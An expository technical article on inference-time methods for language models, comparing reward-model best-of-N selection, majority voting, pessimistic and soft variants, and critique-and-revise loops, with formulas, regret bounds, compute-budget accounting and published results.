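# Best-of-N sampling with a reward model compared with iterative critique and revision

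## How best-of-N selection and iterative revision work

Best-of-N sampling and iterative revision are ways to get a better answer from a language model without changing its weights. In best-of-N sampling, a program draws N answers to the same prompt, a second model scores each one, and the user sees only the answer with the highest score. In iterative revision, the model writes one answer, a critic (often the same model) writes down what is wrong with it, and the model uses that critique to write a new answer. Both methods use more computation than producing a single answer, and computation used for one is not available for the other.

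### The policy and the reward model

The language model that writes the answers is called the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution over possible next tokens. The policy therefore defines a distribution over whole answers, giving each possible answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. A setting called temperature controls how much the draws vary. Best-of-N needs a temperature above zero, because at zero the model always takes the most likely token and the N answers come out essentially identical.

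The *reward model* supplies the scores. Nobody can write down a formula for a good summary, but people can look at two summaries and pick one, and a reward model learns from such picks. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, collected about 65,000 of these comparisons on summaries of Reddit posts. They took a language model that could already summarise, gave it a new final layer that outputs a single number, and trained it to give the preferred summary of each pair the higher number. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired contests, links the numbers to the preferences:

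$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $r$ is the reward model's score. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability this formula assigns to the person's actual choice. The loss and the resulting correction are large when the model ranks a pair in the wrong order, and almost zero when it already ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin.

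Only the differences between scores matter, because adding ten to every score leaves the predicted preference probabilities unchanged (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). A one-point gap corresponds to a predicted chance of about 73% that raters will prefer the higher-scoring answer, and a two-point gap to about 88%.

The score is also only a prediction of what raters would choose, and it reflects both the noise in their judgments and the model's own biases. When Stiennon and colleagues tested their larger reward model on news summaries, it matched the labelers' choices 66.5% of the time, about as often as the labelers agreed with each other (66.9%). It was also biased toward longer summaries. When a person had improved a summary by shortening it, the reward model favored the improved version less often than people did, by at least ten percentage points.

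### Best-of-N, step by step

1. Draw N answers from the policy, independently, all from the same prompt.
2. Run the reward model on each answer together with the prompt, and record the score.
3. Return the answer with the highest score and discard the others.

Suppose the prompt asks for a short email that declines a dinner invitation and proposes another date, and N is 4. (The drafts and scores are invented.)

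| Draft | What it is like | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | Polite, a little stiff, no other date | 0.9 |
| B | Curt, no other date | −0.6 |
| C | Warm, gives a reason, no other date | 1.4 |
| D | Friendly but rambling, no other date | 0.2 |

Best-of-4 returns draft C. By the Bradley-Terry formula, raters should prefer C to A about 62% of the time and C to B about 88% of the time. The selection depends only on the order of the scores, so any rescaling that keeps the order also keeps the winner. Draft C has the highest score of the four, 1.4, but it still fails to do half of what the prompt asked, and selecting it does not add the missing date.

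Stiennon and colleagues trained their main summarisation policies by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They used best-of-N, which they called an "(inefficient) optimization technique", to measure the effects of optimising heavily for a given score, with N as high as 2048.

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) fine-tuned GPT-3 to search the web and answer questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". They then drew 4, 16 or 64 answers and kept the one their reward model ranked first. Raters preferred the best-of-64 answers to single answers from the same policy 68% of the time. They preferred answers from a policy trained by reinforcement learning against the same reward model to those single answers only 58% of the time. Combining the two methods added little to selection alone.

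Nakano and colleagues offer several explanations. With 64 browsing sessions, the system can visit many more pages and judge afterwards which were useful. Reinforcement learning may also have exploited the reward model's mistakes more quickly, a problem known as over-optimisation. The simplest explanation is that best-of-64 gets 64 attempts and the trained policy gets one. The 68 against 58 result is therefore weak evidence for selection itself, although it did show that selection could be worthwhile for anyone willing to use the extra compute when answering.

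Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, describe best-of-N as widely used in practice, and Lambert says the "Pro" tiers of chat products often rely on related techniques. Researchers have also applied best-of-N to agents, which are systems that act over many steps. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) examines a version in which the model proposes several actions at each turn and a separate language model picks one.

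Researchers who train policies by reinforcement learning use best-of-N as a baseline, since it chases the same score without touching the weights.

The other main use of best-of-N is to filter training data. Developers sample many answers to many prompts, keep the highest-scoring ones and fine-tune the policy on them. Lambert gives an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Keeping the best answer to each prompt includes one that scores only 0.6, for the fifth prompt. Keeping the five best answers overall drops that prompt and includes two answers to the third. Lambert calls this training procedure *rejection sampling*, but Nakano and colleagues use the same name for best-of-N at inference. Other methods train a policy to imitate the output of best-of-N with a single sample, to avoid what *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) calls its "N-fold inference cost".

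### The critique-and-revise loop

The standard version of the critique and revision loop is Self-Refine (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), which gives one language model separate instructions for answering, critiquing and revising.

1. The model writes a first answer.
2. The same model receives the prompt and its latest answer, and writes a critique.
3. If the critique contains a signal that no more work is needed, or the rounds have run out, the loop stops and returns the latest answer.
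4. Otherwise the model receives the prompt, every earlier answer and every earlier critique, writes a new answer, and goes back to step 2.

Madaan and colleagues allowed at most four rounds. They used worked examples in the instructions to steer the model towards critiques that identify a specific passage and suggest a specific fix. For draft C of the email, such a critique might be "No other date appears; suggest one before the sign-off."

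The loop as written returns the last answer without checking that it is the best one. On tasks with several criteria, Madaan and colleagues found that a revision could improve one aspect while making another worse, so they had the model produce numerical scores to help choose the output, which adds a small amount of selection to the revision loop.

Self-Refine uses *self-critique*, in which the critic has only the information that the answering model already had. The same loop can also use critiques that draw on outside information, such as a failed software test or a person's comment. These critiques can contain facts that the answering model could not have supplied.

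### Static and interactive feedback

In best-of-N, every answer comes from the same distribution, $\pi(y \mid x)$, so the fourth draft of the email does not depend on the first three or their scores. In the revision loop, the second answer comes from $\pi(y \mid x, y_0, c_0)$, where $y_0$ is the first answer and $c_0$ its critique. The weights are the same, but the added text changes the probabilities of the model's next words. For this reason, Li, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Preference Optimization*, call best-of-N "static feedback", in contrast to their own method, which turns reward scores into critiques.

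Suppose the policy proposes another date in one email out of fifty. Four independent draws then have about an 8% chance of including at least one such email, and the reward model still has to score that email highest for it to be selected. If a critique explicitly asks for another date, the next draft will probably propose one, whereas sampling would typically need dozens of draws to produce one.

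In iterative revision, a critique that identifies a nonexistent fault tends to make the next draft worse, and both the critique and that draft stay in the prompt for later rounds. In best-of-N, a wrong score misranks one candidate but leaves the other N − 1 unchanged.

Madaan and colleagues tested whether the wording of a critique matters, beyond the chance to try again, by comparing revisions made with specific critiques, generic critiques and no critique. On a task of rewriting a review to reverse its sentiment, the model's unrevised answers scored 11.4, while revisions scored 43.2 with specific critiques, 31.2 with generic ones and 0 with none. Revising without a critique was therefore worse than not revising. On speeding up computer programs, unrevised answers scored 23.9, while revisions scored 27.5 with specific critiques, 26.0 with generic ones and 24.8 with none. Another attempt without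 a critique therefore brought only 0.9 of the 3.6 points gained. The critique accounted for the other 2.7 points, 1.5 of them because it was specific.

Best-of-N selection uses feedback statically, only to rank finished answers, while iterative revision uses it interactively, by putting it into the prompt for the next draft. Either method can use a written critique or a bare score.

### Majority voting as the stand-in for best-of-N

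Many studies that compare revision with sampling use no reward model. They draw N solutions and return the most common final answer, a method called *majority voting* or self-consistency. The second name comes from *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022), which tested the method with up to 40 solutions per question. If five attempts at a sum give 18, 24, 18, 20 and 18, the method returns 18. The intuition, according to *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025), is that several lines of reasoning lead to the same correct answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers.

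Majority voting can reduce accuracy when the wrong answers agree. Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Reasoning in Token Economies*, model attempts as independent, each with probability p of being right. As N grows, the probability that the vote is right approaches 1 if p is above one half, and 0 if p is below one half and the wrong answers all agree. With five votes, a p of 0.6 becomes about 0.68 and a p of 0.4 becomes about 0.32. When the wrong answers differ, the right answer can win with less than half the votes, since it only has to outnumber the most common wrong answer.

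Voting appeals to experimenters because it needs no second model and works at any N, so they can plot accuracy against compute. Mirzaei (2026), in *Sample More, Reflect Less*, did this for a model with 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school mathematics. Accuracy rose from 70.1% with one sample and about 300 generated tokens to 80.9% with sixteen samples and about 4,700 tokens. A revision method is worth using only if it is more accurate than voting with the same compute.

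Voting requires answers that a program can match, so it doesn't work for emails or essays. Results from comparisons with voting also don't necessarily apply to best-of-N, since a good reward model can select a correct answer that appears in only one sample in ten, and a poor one can reject a correct majority answer. The term "best-of-N" doesn't always imply a reward model either, since in the method Mirzaei calls "Best-of-N", the model that wrote the eight solutions also picks the winner.

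### What "equal budget" can mean

Almost everyone agrees that a fair comparison gives both methods the same budget. Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls to the model, so, as Mirzaei argues, they should be compared with seven independent attempts rather than one. But calls are only one way to measure the budget, and the choice of measure can determine which method performs better.

If a question has 200 tokens, each solution 300 and a critique 100, a model that writes one answer, one critique and one revision generates 300 + 100 + 300 = 700 tokens. It also reads 1,300 tokens: 200 before the answer, 500 before the critique (question and answer) and 600 before the revision (question, answer and critique). Wang and colleagues calculate the cost in money by multiplying the number of tokens read and the number generated by their respective prices per token, then adding the two. At invented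 prices of 2 dollars per million tokens read and 10 dollars per million generated, the round costs just under one cent.

The table shows how many solutions could be sampled within the same budget. It counts the shared question once, as Wang and colleagues do for parallel samples. For best-of-N, it adds 500 tokens per solution for the reward model to read, and weights them the same as tokens the policy reads. A smaller reward model would use less compute.

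| Unit | One answer, critique and revision | Solutions for majority voting | Solutions for best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Tokens generated | 700 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Tokens generated and read | 2,000 | 6 | 2.3 |
| Money | 0.96 cents | 3.1 | 2.3 |
| Waiting time | 700 tokens in sequence | As many as the hardware runs at once | As many as the hardware runs at once |

One round of revision has to outperform voting among two to six answers, depending on how compute is counted, and that is before considering waiting time. Counting only answers understates the compute revision uses because it omits the critique. Counting generated tokens includes the critique but not all of the rereading.

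Wang and colleagues prefer to count total tokens. Mirzaei counts only generated tokens because the cost of reading prompts depends on how a provider caches and batches them, but concedes that this way of counting is the most favourable to the critique methods.

The model also rereads more text each round, because Self-Refine keeps its full history in the prompt. Over three rounds on the question above, the model generates 1,500 tokens and reads 4,700. *Think More or Read More?* (Nguyen, Gupta and Le, 2026) covers the case where reading and writing share one fixed window of tokens. In that case, each token of an old draft leaves room for one fewer token of new reasoning, while an independent attempt can use the whole window except the part taken up by the question.

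The methods differ most in how long the user waits. Best-of-N can generate its N answers in parallel, so the user waits for the slowest answer and then for the scoring. Iterative revision must finish each answer before critiquing it, and finish the critique before revising. On problems from a 2024 mathematics tournament, *Do Not Waste Your Rollouts* (2026) reports 366 seconds for majority voting over 128 samples and 1,382 seconds for self-refinement.

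The ranking can reverse depending on whether efficiency is measured in tokens or time. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared majority voting with letting a model reason for longer in a single sequence, which is sequential, like revision. The long sequence was more efficient per token, but voting reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster in elapsed time.

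Parallel draws use memory and processors that could be serving other users, and delays lengthen as a server fills up. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Peter I., 2026) converts waiting time into an equivalent number of generations and adds it to the number actually drawn. By this measure, the right N for the same prompt is larger on a quiet server than on a busy one.

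## What theory says best-of-N can and cannot achieve

With a perfect scorer, extra draws never make best-of-N worse, and short formulas give the chance of finding a correct answer and the chance of beating an ordinary one. Extra draws can hurt when the scorer is a reward model that makes mistakes, because each draw is also another chance to produce a bad answer that the model overrates.

### With a perfect scorer

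Suppose each answer has probability $p$ of being correct, independently of the others. All N are wrong with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the candidate coverage, the probability that at least one of them is correct, is

$$1-(1-p)^N$$

With a perfect scorer, best-of-N picks a correct answer whenever at least one draw is correct, so its accuracy is $1-(1-p)^N$, where $p$ is the chance that a single draw is correct. If the policy never writes a correct answer, increasing N doesn't help. In the email example, one draft in fifty proposed another date. Sixteen drafts include such an email 28% of the time and 64 drafts 73% of the time, but it takes 149 drafts to pass 95%. For small $p$, reaching 95% takes about $3/p$ draws.

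Emails and essays are rarely just right or wrong, so researchers often ask instead how frequently the selected answer beats a fresh draw from the same policy. Put the N candidates and the fresh draw together. Each of these N + 1 answers is equally likely to have the highest score, and the selected answer loses only if the fresh draw has it. The selected answer therefore wins with probability

$$\frac{N}{N+1}$$

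The argument works for any scorer, however bad, as long as the same scorer is used to decide which answer wins. If the scorer counted words, best-of-64 would win 98.5% of the time on word count. When human raters chose the winner in the WebGPT experiments, best-of-64 won only 68% of the time.

Ties lower the win rate. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the win rate is at most N/(N+1) when a tie counts as half a win. If a policy gives each of two answers half the time, best-of-N almost always returns the better one as N grows, but a fresh draw from the policy matches it half the time, so the win rate never exceeds 75%.

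### How far selection moves the policy

The answers that best-of-N returns follow a different distribution from the policy's. The KL divergence measures how different: it is the average, over the answers best-of-N returns, of the logarithm of how much more likely selection made each one. Researchers watch this number because a small divergence suggests that the system has kept most of the original policy's abilities. It also lets them plot best-of-N and reinforcement learning on the same axis. The usual formula, in nats, is

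$$\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

The derivation starts with $u$, the fraction of ordinary draws that an answer outscores. For a single draw, $u$ is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For the highest-scoring of $N$ draws, $u$ has density $Nu^{N-1}$, so selection multiplies the probability of an answer at $u$ by that factor. The average logarithm of the factor under the new density is $\log N+(N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u]$. Since $\mathbb{E}[\log u]=-1/N$, this equals $\log N-(N-1)/N$.

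| N | Candidate coverage when p = 0.02 | Chance of beating a fresh draw, by the scorer | KL formula (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.8% | 80.0% | 0.64 |
| 16 | 27.6% | 94.1% | 1.84 |
| 64 | 72.6% | 98.5% | 3.17 |

Beirami and colleagues showed that the KL formula, which many papers treated as exact, is in general only an upper bound, because its derivation assumes that no two draws give the same answer. With the two-answer policy, selection can at most double the probability of the better answer, so the divergence never exceeds $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 3.17 nats at N = 64 and keeps growing with N.

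The formula's error is small when repeated answers are unlikely. If no single answer has probability above $\delta$, the formula overshoots by at most $2N(N-1)\delta$. With 64 draws, the error is guaranteed to be below 0.1 nats if every answer has a probability below about one in 80,000. Long essays easily meet this condition, but one-word replies cannot. Beirami and colleagues found the formula already loose at about 20 draws on the prompt "What is the capital of France?" Because the formula overstates the distance, published plots that used it, if anything, made best-of-N look worse than it is.

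Drawing answers until one's score reaches a fixed threshold gives higher scores than best-of-N for the same average number of draws, but lower scores for the same KL divergence from the policy. Beirami and colleagues compared the two methods. If one answer in sixteen reaches the threshold, the threshold method takes 16 draws on average, and its result beats a fresh draw from the policy 96.9% of the time, against 94.1% for best-of-16. But its divergence is 2.77 nats, compared with 1.84 for best-of-16.

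### When the scorer makes mistakes

None of these formulas measures whether the selected answer is good. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) states that best-of-N can reach a win rate of N/(N+1) under the reward model while its true shortfall grows with the square root of N.

That result about the shortfall comes from *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025). The paper assumes that each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ has an unobserved true reward $r^*(x,y)$ and a reward-model score $\hat r(x,y)$, both between 0 and a maximum $R_{\max}$. The *regret* of best-of-N is the average true reward of some better policy $\pi^*$ minus the average true reward of the answers that best-of-N returns.

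The regret depends on two properties of the prompt. One is the mean squared error of the reward model,

$$\varepsilon^2=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(\hat r(x,y)-r^*(x,y))^2\big]$$

where the average runs over ordinary draws from the policy $\pi$. This average can hide terrible mistakes on rare answers. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and the reward model is perfect except for one worthless answer, which has probability 1 in 10,000 and gets the top score. The mean squared error is only 0.0001. With 64 draws that answer appears 0.6% of the time. With 10,000 draws it appears 63% of the time, and nothing can outscore it.

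The other property is the coverage coefficient,

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi(y\mid x)}\right]$$

The coefficient measures how much more probability the better policy gives to its own answers than the original policy does. A large value is bad. If one in fifty of the original policy's emails proposes another date, and the better policy writes only those emails, the coefficient is 50. Di, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Best-of-Majority* that when exactly one answer is correct and the original policy gives it with probability $p$, the coefficient is $1/p$.

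Huang and colleagues prove that, once N is larger than a multiple of $C\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)$, the regret of best-of-N is at most a constant times

$$\frac{R_{\max}\,C\,\log(R_{\max}/\varepsilon)}{N}+\sqrt{N\varepsilon^2}$$

The term that falls as 1/N accounts for the chance that the N draws may not include the better policy's good answers. The term that grows as the square root of N accounts for errors in the reward model. Best-of-N can return an answer only if one of the N draws produced it, so selection multiplies an answer's probability by at most N. The reward model's mean squared error on returned answers is therefore at most $N\varepsilon^2$, and its average error is at most $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$.

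To illustrate how the result changes with N, we can set the unknown constants to one, the numerator of the search term to 10 and the error $\varepsilon$ to 0.05. The resulting values are useful only for comparing one N with another.

| N | Search term, 10/N | Error term, 0.05√N | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.63 | 0.20 | 0.83 |
| 54 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 256 | 0.04 | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| 1,024 | 0.01 | 1.60 | 1.61 |

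The sum is lowest near N = 54. With 256 draws the bound is no better than with 16, at sixteen times the cost.

An upper bound can overstate the real regret, which might not rise with N at all. Huang and colleagues therefore also construct worst cases in which regret does grow with the square root of N, up to logarithmic factors. Results may be better with real policies and reward models, though experiments also find that true quality often rises and then falls as N grows.

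The growth must stop eventually, since regret cannot exceed the full range of the reward. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) derives a different bound that stays finite as N goes to infinity. With enough draws, best-of-N is practically certain to return the answer the reward model scores highest, and drawing more changes nothing. However, this bound depends on the reward model's largest error on any answer rather than its average error, and the largest error is 1 in the example of the worthless email with a perfect score.

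### When tuning N is enough

Someone who knew the reward model's error $\varepsilon$ and the coverage coefficient $C$ could choose the best N. Huang and colleagues show that the regret is then proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, for fixed $C$ and ignoring logarithms. They also prove that every method that only draws and scores answers has a regret of at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$ in some cases, which is proportional to $\varepsilon$. The difference matters when the reward model is good. At $\varepsilon=0.01$, for example, $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ is about 0.046, more than four times $\varepsilon$.

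In the example above, halving the error from 0.05 to 0.025 moves the best N from 54 to 86 and lowers the sum from 0.55 to 0.35. The bound falls by only 37%, even though the reward model is twice as accurate, because any choice of N is a compromise. A larger N makes the samples more likely to include a good answer, but it also makes the reward model's mistakes more likely to affect which answer is chosen.

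How badly these jobs conflict depends on the better policy. The coverage coefficient C is an average, so a few of the better policy's answers may be thousands of times rarer under the original policy than under the better one. Best-of-N will usually miss those answers, and the share it misses can shrink as slowly as C/N as N grows.

If instead no answer is more than $C_\infty$ times rarer under the original policy, the search term falls exponentially, as $e^{-N/C_\infty}$, so a few times $C_\infty$ draws are enough to make it small. With $C_\infty=10$, the same error of 0.05 and constants again set to one, the best N is about 31. Halving the error raises the best N only to about 39 and lowers the bound by 45%. A well-chosen N then gives regret proportional to $\varepsilon$, up to a logarithmic factor, so best-of-N does not need to be replaced in this case.

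This covers many practical tasks. When answers are either right or wrong, the best policy can spread its probability over the correct answers in the same proportions as the original policy, and $C_\infty$ is no larger than $C$. Graded quality is harder because the better policy may concentrate on a few excellent answers that the original policy almost never produces.

Sriraman and Block reach a more favorable conclusion by measuring success as the chance that the selected answer has a higher true reward than a fresh draw. They measure the reward model's error by how often it misranks two ordinary answers. Like best-of-N, this ranking error depends only on the order of the scores, whereas mean squared error changes if every score is multiplied by ten. Under these definitions, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

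Block also co-wrote the less favourable result, and the two do not conflict. The hard cases in the earlier proof give rare answers an enormous true reward, so missing them greatly lowers the average reward. When answers are compared in pairs, a superb answer still counts as only one win. The win rate seems the more natural measure for a chatbot that people rate by comparing answers. Where one terrible answer can do serious damage, average reward reflects how bad that answer is, which the win rate does not.

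Best-of-N still over-optimises under the win-rate measure when N is too large. Sriraman and Block propose a simple fix, which is to draw N answers and return one at random from the top $N/M$ instead of the highest-scoring one. With N = 1,000 and M = 50, this returns one of the 20 best. The risk from reward-model errors then depends on M, and increasing N only makes the estimate of the top fraction more precise. Someone still has to choose M, so Sriraman and Block expect plain best-of-N to remain the usual method wherever people can tune N.

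### Inference-time pessimism

Huang and colleagues propose a different remedy, *inference-time pessimism*, which also separates the amount of computation from the degree of trust in the reward model. The name comes from reinforcement learning, where pessimistic methods treat uncertain estimates as probably too high. The parameter $\beta$ controls how cautious the method is.

1. Draw N answers and score them.
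2. Find the threshold $\lambda$ at which the weights $\max\big(0,(\hat r-\lambda)/\beta\big)$ average exactly one over the N answers.
3. Go through a batch of N answers one at a time. Reject any answer that scores below the threshold, and accept any other with probability $(\hat r-\lambda)/(R_{\max}-\lambda)$.
4. Return the first accepted answer. If the program rejects all of them, return one extra draw without scoring it.

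The published algorithm draws a fresh batch for step 3, though in the experiments Huang and colleagues reused the first.

Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the scores of the four emails in the earlier example are 0.6 for A, 0 for B, 0.8 for C and 0.32 for D. With $\beta=0.1$, the threshold is 0.5 and the weights are 1 for A, 3 for C and 0 for the other two, which average 1. When an email's turn comes, the program accepts A with probability 0.2 and C with probability 0.6. With $\beta=0.05$, the threshold rises to 0.6 and only C can be accepted, as in best-of-4. With $\beta=0.5$, even the curt draft B has a small chance of being accepted.

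These weights approximate the policy that maximises the average score minus $\beta$ times the *chi-squared divergence* from the original policy, a measure of distance that heavily penalises large increases in an answer's probability. With scores between 0 and 1 and $\beta=0.1$, that policy makes no answer more than 11 times as likely as before, whereas best-of-N can make an answer up to N times as likely. An overrated answer that the original policy produces once in 10,000 draws therefore stays rare under pessimism, even with a million draws.

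Huang and colleagues prove that setting $\beta$ close to $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$ makes the regret proportional to $\sqrt{C\varepsilon^2}$, the best attainable rate. For any fixed $\beta$, the guarantee holds as N grows. True quality can still decline if it starts above the guaranteed level, but it cannot fall below that level. The method needs a number of draws proportional to $1/\varepsilon$, compared with $\varepsilon^{-2/3}$ for a tuned best-of-N. Ignoring constants, that is 100 draws instead of about 22 at $\varepsilon=0.01$.

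Huang and colleagues tested pessimism on grade-school mathematics problems (GSM8K), harder competition problems, and multiple-choice questions in mathematics and chemistry. They generated about 20,000 answers to each question and simulated smaller samples from them. The table gives the GSM8K results for Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft language model, with four reward models and 8,192 draws.

| Reward model | Best-of-N, accuracy gain over one draw (%) | Pessimism, accuracy gain over one draw (%) |
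|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | −5.6 ± 1.1 | 0.9 ± 0.9 |
| Gemma-RM (2 billion) | 4.1 ± 1.1 | 5.6 ± 0.9 |
| Llama-RM (3 billion) | 12.1 ± 1.0 | 12.0 ± 0.9 |
| Armo-RM (7 billion) | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 12.4 ± 0.9 |

With the smallest reward model, best-of-N with 8,192 samples did worse than a single answer. Pessimism prevented this loss but hardly improved on a single answer. With the two largest reward models, there was little loss to prevent, and best-of-N did slightly better than pessimism. Huang and colleagues say that many of the differences across their tasks are not statistically significant. They suspect this is because every answer in these tasks is either right or wrong, a setting where their theory predicts that a tuned best-of-N should do well.

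The comparison also favours pessimism because it uses the best $\beta$ for pessimism but a very large, untuned N for best-of-N. Sriraman and Block note that when the researchers tuned N, best-of-N mostly matched or beat pessimism in quality or in the number of samples it needed. The experiments therefore support pessimism as a safeguard when N cannot be tuned, but they are weak evidence that it selects better answers than well-tuned best-of-N.

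*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) argues that the method rejects too many unusual answers that are actually better. Its alternative trains a small predictor to reproduce the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then lowers an answer's score where the predictor fails, since that answer is probably atypical. On GSM8K, accuracy kept improving with N under this alternative, while under ordinary best-of-N it rose and then fell.

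Di and colleagues propose a simpler form of caution for tasks where answers repeat. Their method discards answers that appear too rarely among the N samples, then picks the highest-scoring ones that remain. An answer that makes up a substantial share of the samples cannot have a huge scoring error unless the reward model's average error is also large, so its score is more trustworthy. They prove that this method is optimal when the user may submit several answers and only one has to be right. In their mathematics experiments, it beat both best-of-N and majority voting. It would be useless for the emails, since no two drafts are the same.

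### Soft best-of-N

Soft best-of-N replaces the hard choice of the highest score with a weighted lottery. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) defines it as follows:

1. Draw N answers from the policy and score them.
2. Give each answer a weight $e^{\hat r/T}$, where $T$ is a temperature.
3. Return one answer at random, with probability proportional to its weight.

This temperature controls the choice among finished answers. It is separate from the temperature that controls how the policy writes them. As $T$ approaches zero, the lottery becomes ordinary best-of-N. As it grows, every candidate becomes equally likely, which amounts to a single draw from the policy. For the four emails and the rescaled scores, the methods choose with these probabilities:

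| Draft | Score | Best-of-4 | Pessimism weights, β = 0.1 | Soft best-of-4, T = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| B | 0.00 | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| C | 0.80 | 100% | 75% | 68% |
| D | 0.32 | 0% | 0% | 6% |

As N grows, soft best-of-N approaches the policy that maximises average score minus the temperature $T$ times the KL divergence. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the remaining distance to that policy, also measured as a KL divergence, shrinks in proportion to 1/N. The number of draws needed to get close depends heavily on $T$. For scores between 0 and 1 and 64 draws, the bound on the remaining distance is about 0.57 nats at $T = 0.2$ but 86 nats at $T = 0.1$, which is too loose to be useful.

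That proof takes the scores as given, so it shows that the lottery comes close to its target but not that the target is good. Aminian and colleagues account for errors in the reward model. In their bounds, smoothing reduces the damage from these errors but adds a loss because it sometimes chooses lower-scoring answers. If the reward model is perfect, there is no damage to reduce, so plain best-of-N has the better bound. If the reward model is poor, some intermediate temperature can have a better bound.

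Their small experiment fits this. The policy was OLMo-2, an open model with one billion parameters, and a separate language model judged the true quality of its answers. With a weak reward model, quality fell at large N, but it fell less with the lottery.

The KL penalty restrains selection less than the chi-squared penalty does. With scores between 0 and 1, a temperature of 0.1 and enough draws, soft best-of-N can make one answer up to $e^{10}$ (about 22,000) times as likely as another that the policy wrote equally often. Huang and colleagues consider this limit too weak and cite a proof that a KL penalty can miss the best attainable rate at every setting.

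Whether the stronger caution helps seems to depend on the prompt. In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) studied how scores are distributed near the top of their range. When high scores are extremely rare, their theory favours soft best-of-N, because pessimism gives too little extra weight to the few answers worth finding. It favours pessimism when many answers score close to the maximum, because the tiny differences among those scores are mostly error.

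In tests with up to 1,024 draws on mathematics, multiple-choice questions and general instructions, best-of-N and soft best-of-N typically over-optimised, while pessimism stopped improving early. A method that estimated the top of the distribution for each prompt and used the estimate to adjust its level of pessimism did better than all three. The estimate is noisy below about 50 draws, so the method helps least at the small values of N that are practical for most people.

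Each of these methods has a setting to choose, and the ideal value depends on the reward model's unknown errors. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proposes a procedure, HedgeTune, for finding it. Having to tune $\beta$ or $T$ instead of N still helps, because one can then use more computation without relying more on the reward model.

### What these results assume

The regret bounds assume that true quality is a single number with a known maximum. People's preferences may not fit on one scale, for instance if they prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) instead uses a model of pairwise preferences. From N samples, it computes a mixture of answers with the highest possible worst-case win rate against any rival, and it proves upper and lower bounds that match up to a constant.

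Most of the bounds describe the worst case, leave out constants, and measure the reward model's error on ordinary samples, so a practitioner cannot use them to calculate the right N for a given prompt. The proofs measure computation by the number of answers sampled and scored, regardless of answer length or waiting time.

In Huang and colleagues' *sample-and-evaluate framework*, a method can draw any number of answers from $\pi(y\mid x)$ and score them, but every draw must use the same prompt. The method cannot add an earlier answer, or a comment on it, to the prompt for the next draw. Their claim that no method can do better applies only under this restriction, as does Sriraman and Block's.

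In iterative revision, the first revision already breaks the rule, because the model samples it from a new prompt that includes a critique. For emails that propose another date, the coverage coefficient is 50 for every method in the framework. If nine out of ten revisions include a date after a critique, the coefficient for the new prompt is about 1.1. The theory of best-of-N cannot predict how often a critique will help this much or how often it will mislead the model. Sriraman and Block list sampling that adapts to earlier answers as an open question for their framework, and other work has proved that sequential sampling can do better in some settings.

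## What theory says revision can add

A revision step raises accuracy when it repairs more wrong answers than it spoils right ones. Let $p$ be the accuracy of the first answers, $r$ the share of wrong first answers that revision makes right, and $d$ the share of right first answers that it makes wrong. After one revision, the right answers are the ones that stayed right, $p(1-d)$, plus the repaired ones, $(1-p)r$. Subtracting $p$ gives the change in accuracy:

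$$\Delta=(1-p)\,r-p\,d$$

The change is positive exactly when

$$p<\frac{r}{r+d}$$

In *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) use both formulas to analyse a benchmark and call them "elementary accounting". The formulas hold for any revision method, whatever the critique contains.

Suppose $r$ is 0.3 and $d$ is 0.1, so the threshold is 0.75. A model that is right 40% of the time gains 14 percentage points and reaches 54%. With the same $r$ and $d$, a model that is right 90% of the time loses 6 points, because it has far more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to repair.

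If a model ignores its first answer and the critique and simply answers again, then $r=p$ and $d=1-p$, so its accuracy does not change. At $p=0.4$, a fresh attempt turns 40% of wrong answers into right ones. The revision in the example repairs only 30%, so its advantage over a fresh attempt comes entirely from turning fewer right answers into wrong ones.

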